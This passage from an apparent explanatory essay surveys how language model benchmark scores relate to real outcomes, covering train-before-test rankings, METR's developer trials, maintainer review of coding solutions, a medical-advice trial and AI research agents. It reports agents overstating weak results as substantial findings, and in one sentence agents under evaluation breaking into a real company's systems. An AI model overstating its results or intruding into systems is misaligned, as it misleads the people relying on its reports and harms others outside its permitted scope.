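Hardt's remedy for language models' unequal preparation is to train them all for a benchmark before testing any of them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, including GSM8k. They briefly trained every model further on each benchmark's practice questions, producing 1,464 retrained models, and tested these on the benchmark's separate test questions.

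They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If $p$ is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

Without the extra training, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. With it, the average tau rose to 0.76, and the share fell to 12%. Tau increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

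The retrained models' scores also depended more on a single underlying factor, which accounted for 86% of the variation across benchmarks, up from 70% before retraining. Models trained with more computing power tended to score higher on this factor. Among models without additional training to follow instructions, those that were better at predicting ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data, usually ranked higher after retraining (a tau of 0.78).

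This supports Hardt's explanation, because equal practice removed half of the disagreement. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any fair test would rank the largest above the smallest. The study is therefore weaker evidence about models of similar ability. It also includes none of the leading commercial models, whose makers often don't allow this kind of retraining, and many newer benchmarks lack the practice questions it requires.

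Equal practice would not remove contamination in the strict sense, where a model has memorised the test answers, because the practice questions would not give those answers to the other models. A ranking after practice suits a company that plans to retrain a model for its own work. Someone who will use a chatbot without retraining it is better served by a ranking of current performance, even if the best model's lead comes from earlier practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept this limitation and recommend their method as an addition to ordinary testing.

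### Scores that guide and scores that certify

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* (2026) distinguishes a score that helps researchers choose a direction from one that certifies a system as ready for use. A score used as a compass has to put models in roughly the right order, while one used as a certificate has to indicate something outside the test, such as how often a system will fail at a hospital. Koyejo borrows the distinction from education and programme evaluation, where formative assessment helps to improve something and summative assessment judges the finished result.

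He thinks critics and defenders of benchmarks talk past each other because they have different uses in mind. He cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) with people who had used benchmarks or decided not to. Academics considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, while people in product development and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions.

Koyejo cites *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) for the critics' side. The paper objects to treating scores on a few influential datasets, including ImageNet, as measures of general progress in AI. A dataset holds a limited selection of tasks chosen for practical reasons, so a high score on it can't establish a general ability, even if the labels are careful, no task is faulty and no question has leaked. Koyejo accepts this as an argument against using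 benchmarks to certify general ability, but thinks critics go too far when they conclude that benchmarks are useless for research.

The ranking of models can also change on new data. Koyejo says ImageNetV2 proves that a ranking can survive new and harder data, but not that it generally will, and that training aimed at the test can upset it. The unequal drops on GSM1k are an example. He argues that such failures matter less in research, because a group that follows a misleading score mostly wastes its own time. If an unready system passes a test and goes into use, it harms people who had no part in the decision. A company can at least try a system on a small scale first, but a regulator often has to decide on published evidence, while developers work to exceed whatever score the rule requires.

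OpenAI says its benchmark results inform decisions about model releases and safety, so it uses them partly as certificates. Which errors are dangerous depends on the decision. For a customer who wants to hand over programming work to a model, the main risk is that leaked answers or lenient checks have inflated the score. For a company deciding whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards, the main risk is a score that is too low, which can happen when the checks reject correct programs or the harness deletes the model's reasoning after every move.

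## Language model scores against results in real work

Since 2024, researchers have tested how well language model scores predict useful work by measuring the work itself, in studies of programmers, members of the public seeking medical advice, and AI agents attempting research. In most of these studies, the results fell well short of what the scores suggested. Unfamiliar inputs, the usual reason image classifiers failed, explain only part of the shortfall. People also had difficulty using the models, the tests left out much of what counts as success, and faster work at one stage created a backlog at the next.

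### Programmers on their own projects

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on large open-source projects. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, which took two hours on average. The programmers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin toss, they could not appear more productive by splitting work into smaller pieces.

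| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been slight, but a large speedup is very unlikely for these programmers and tasks. Even after finishing the work, the programmers thought AI had sped them up. Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

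Screen recordings show that programmers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to instruct the AI, wait for it and check its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five: over-optimism about the tools, the programmers' deep knowledge of their projects, the projects' size (1.1 million lines of code on average), unreliable output, and the models' lack of information about unwritten conventions. The evidence for any single cause is weak, because 16 people are too few to divide into groups.

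The models lacked knowledge that the programmers had never written down. Unfamiliar code was probably a smaller problem, since the projects were public and popular and the models had very likely trained on some of their code. Programmers who know a project that well also have the least to gain from help, and the same tools might have sped up a newcomer.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

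METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven take 9.5 hours each and three take one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69.5, about 30%. If the programmer leaves the three quick tasks out of the study, the measured saving is only 5%.

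The second trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. Quoting the 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools would be wrong, but METR regards its newer data as very weak evidence of how large the speedup has become.

### What automated tests leave out

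When the first trial found a slowdown, the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR (2026) found a partial explanation by showing models' solutions to project maintainers, who review each pull request (a proposed change to the code) and either merge it or ask for changes.

Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 by people. METR did not tell them which were which. The projects had already merged all 47 human pull requests, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that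 passed the tests.

Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's style. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the additional passing solutions were badly written. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models, so a project with strict standards could choose the wrong model if it relied on test scores alone.

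METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which good work fails the tests. Maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 tasks and would have accepted a failed solution for only one of those tasks. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests, but a solution can fail an unfair test and still be wrong for other reasons.

METR found that a score of 60% does not mean a model would resolve 60% of a project's problems. It does not conclude that the models cannot produce acceptable work, because they had one attempt at each task, whereas a programmer would normally receive comments and try again.

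### Reviewing and releasing the extra code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. (The first author is Hao He, not the Kaiming He of the 2015 ImageNet claims.) In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. In a dataset of 196,212 pull requests, the monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

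AI may not have caused the whole rise. The group compared developers with colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI had raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the average gain after adoption at about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with experience. AI probably raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

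The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects started since 2022, but by about 12% in older ones. The smaller gain in older projects fits METR's first trial, whose projects were ten years old on average, although the company's newer projects also used more modern technology.

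The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The company still merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and developers did not undo a larger share of changes. These figures are some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but many defects never lead anyone to undo a change, and a merge is weaker evidence of good code when fewer people have examined it.

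In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same period may have been using it privately. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives their combined effect.

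| Stage of the work | Level after adoption, where 1 is the level before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

This study found that commits rose by 140% and releases by 30%, excluding the effect of agents that work alone. The usual summary compares the 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which includes those agents and so slightly overstates the gap. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Eastwood explains that the researchers did not estimate the agents' effect on releases because such agents can't release software.

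Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. People still have to review, test and release the code, and more code is a poor substitute for their effort. The researchers measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one can more easily replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage and equal weights, output $Y$ depends on the supply of code $X$ and on later human effort $H$:

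$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1 and the supply of code rises to 2.8, output rises to only 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it to 1.26. With code at 2.8, a 10% increase in human effort would raise output to 1.36. In a business like this, a better score on a coding test would bring little more finished software unless reviewing and releasing also became faster.

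More new apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The apps may be low quality, or people may need more time to discover them. The data also omit software that companies write for their own use, which may provide some of the benefit.

### Medical advice for the public

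In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 people in Britain between August and October 2024. Each person read a description of a patient's symptoms and circumstances, then named possible conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in a control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

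| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition than the people with a model. Its odds were 1.76 times as high, which would put its success rate near 47% if about a third of the people with a model succeeded. All the groups chose the right action about equally often, in roughly 43% of cases.

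The first loss of accuracy, from about 95% to 69%, is the closest parallel to the failures in vision. A scenario written by doctors contains everything a model needs, but many participants left some of it out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Small differences in wording also had large effects on the models' answers. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. At the Thai eye clinics, too, the published accuracy had applied only to inputs good enough for the system.

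The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Their lack of medical training probably doesn't fully explain this. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

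Ordinary tests did not predict these failures. The group tested the models on 236 medical exam questions from MedQA that covered the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a right answer. The group also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did best on different scenarios from the real participants.

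Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, so real patients might try harder and would know their own symptoms better. But the control group worked under the same conditions, so low motivation is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups. The age of the models is a more serious limitation, because a newer model might ask better questions and give clearer advice. Only another trial with real people could establish whether it does.

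### Research without an answer key

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, further computing credit, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

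The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear failures, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to those of the original authors. They then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or made-up datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

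As instructed, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers. These reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

A model's score can change greatly with the harness, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. Nearly all the same failures appeared, which makes it less likely that a fault in the first harness caused them.

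Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review can also be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second round would reject about half of the accepted papers. The agents also had only six days for questions the authors had worked on for months, so the study does not show how the agents would compare with a researcher who had a week.

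Agents have beaten experts at research tasks, such as training a small language model faster, where somebody else had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. The agents in these case studies had to make those decisions themselves and failed largely because they made them badly.

### Where tests understated ability

The gap between scores and results has also narrowed in places. The programmers who returned for METR's second trial went from an estimated slowdown to an estimated speedup within about a year, even though the trial probably did not include the tasks on which AI helped most. The merge check covered models only up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave them no second attempt. Becker and colleagues had earlier found that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation and tests. An agent that receives comments may be able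 to correct such faults.

A narrow test can also miss helpful or harmful things that agents do. In July 2026, agents under evaluation broke into a real company's systems, as METR describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

Epoch AI looked for larger gains in the public record of OpenAI's Codex project. Three AI models estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours, by these estimates. A benchmark that gives one agent one task at a time can't measure a gain like this, because a programmer may run several agents at once. The estimates could be too high if the merged code is longer than it needs to be.

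The largest claims come from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, provided that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Kwa says others at METR disagree. The condition about code quality and length is hard to accept without evidence, because lines of code grew 17-fold among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, while releases grew by less than a third. But research code can be useful without a public release, so Anthropic may have different bottlenecks, such as computing power for experiments.
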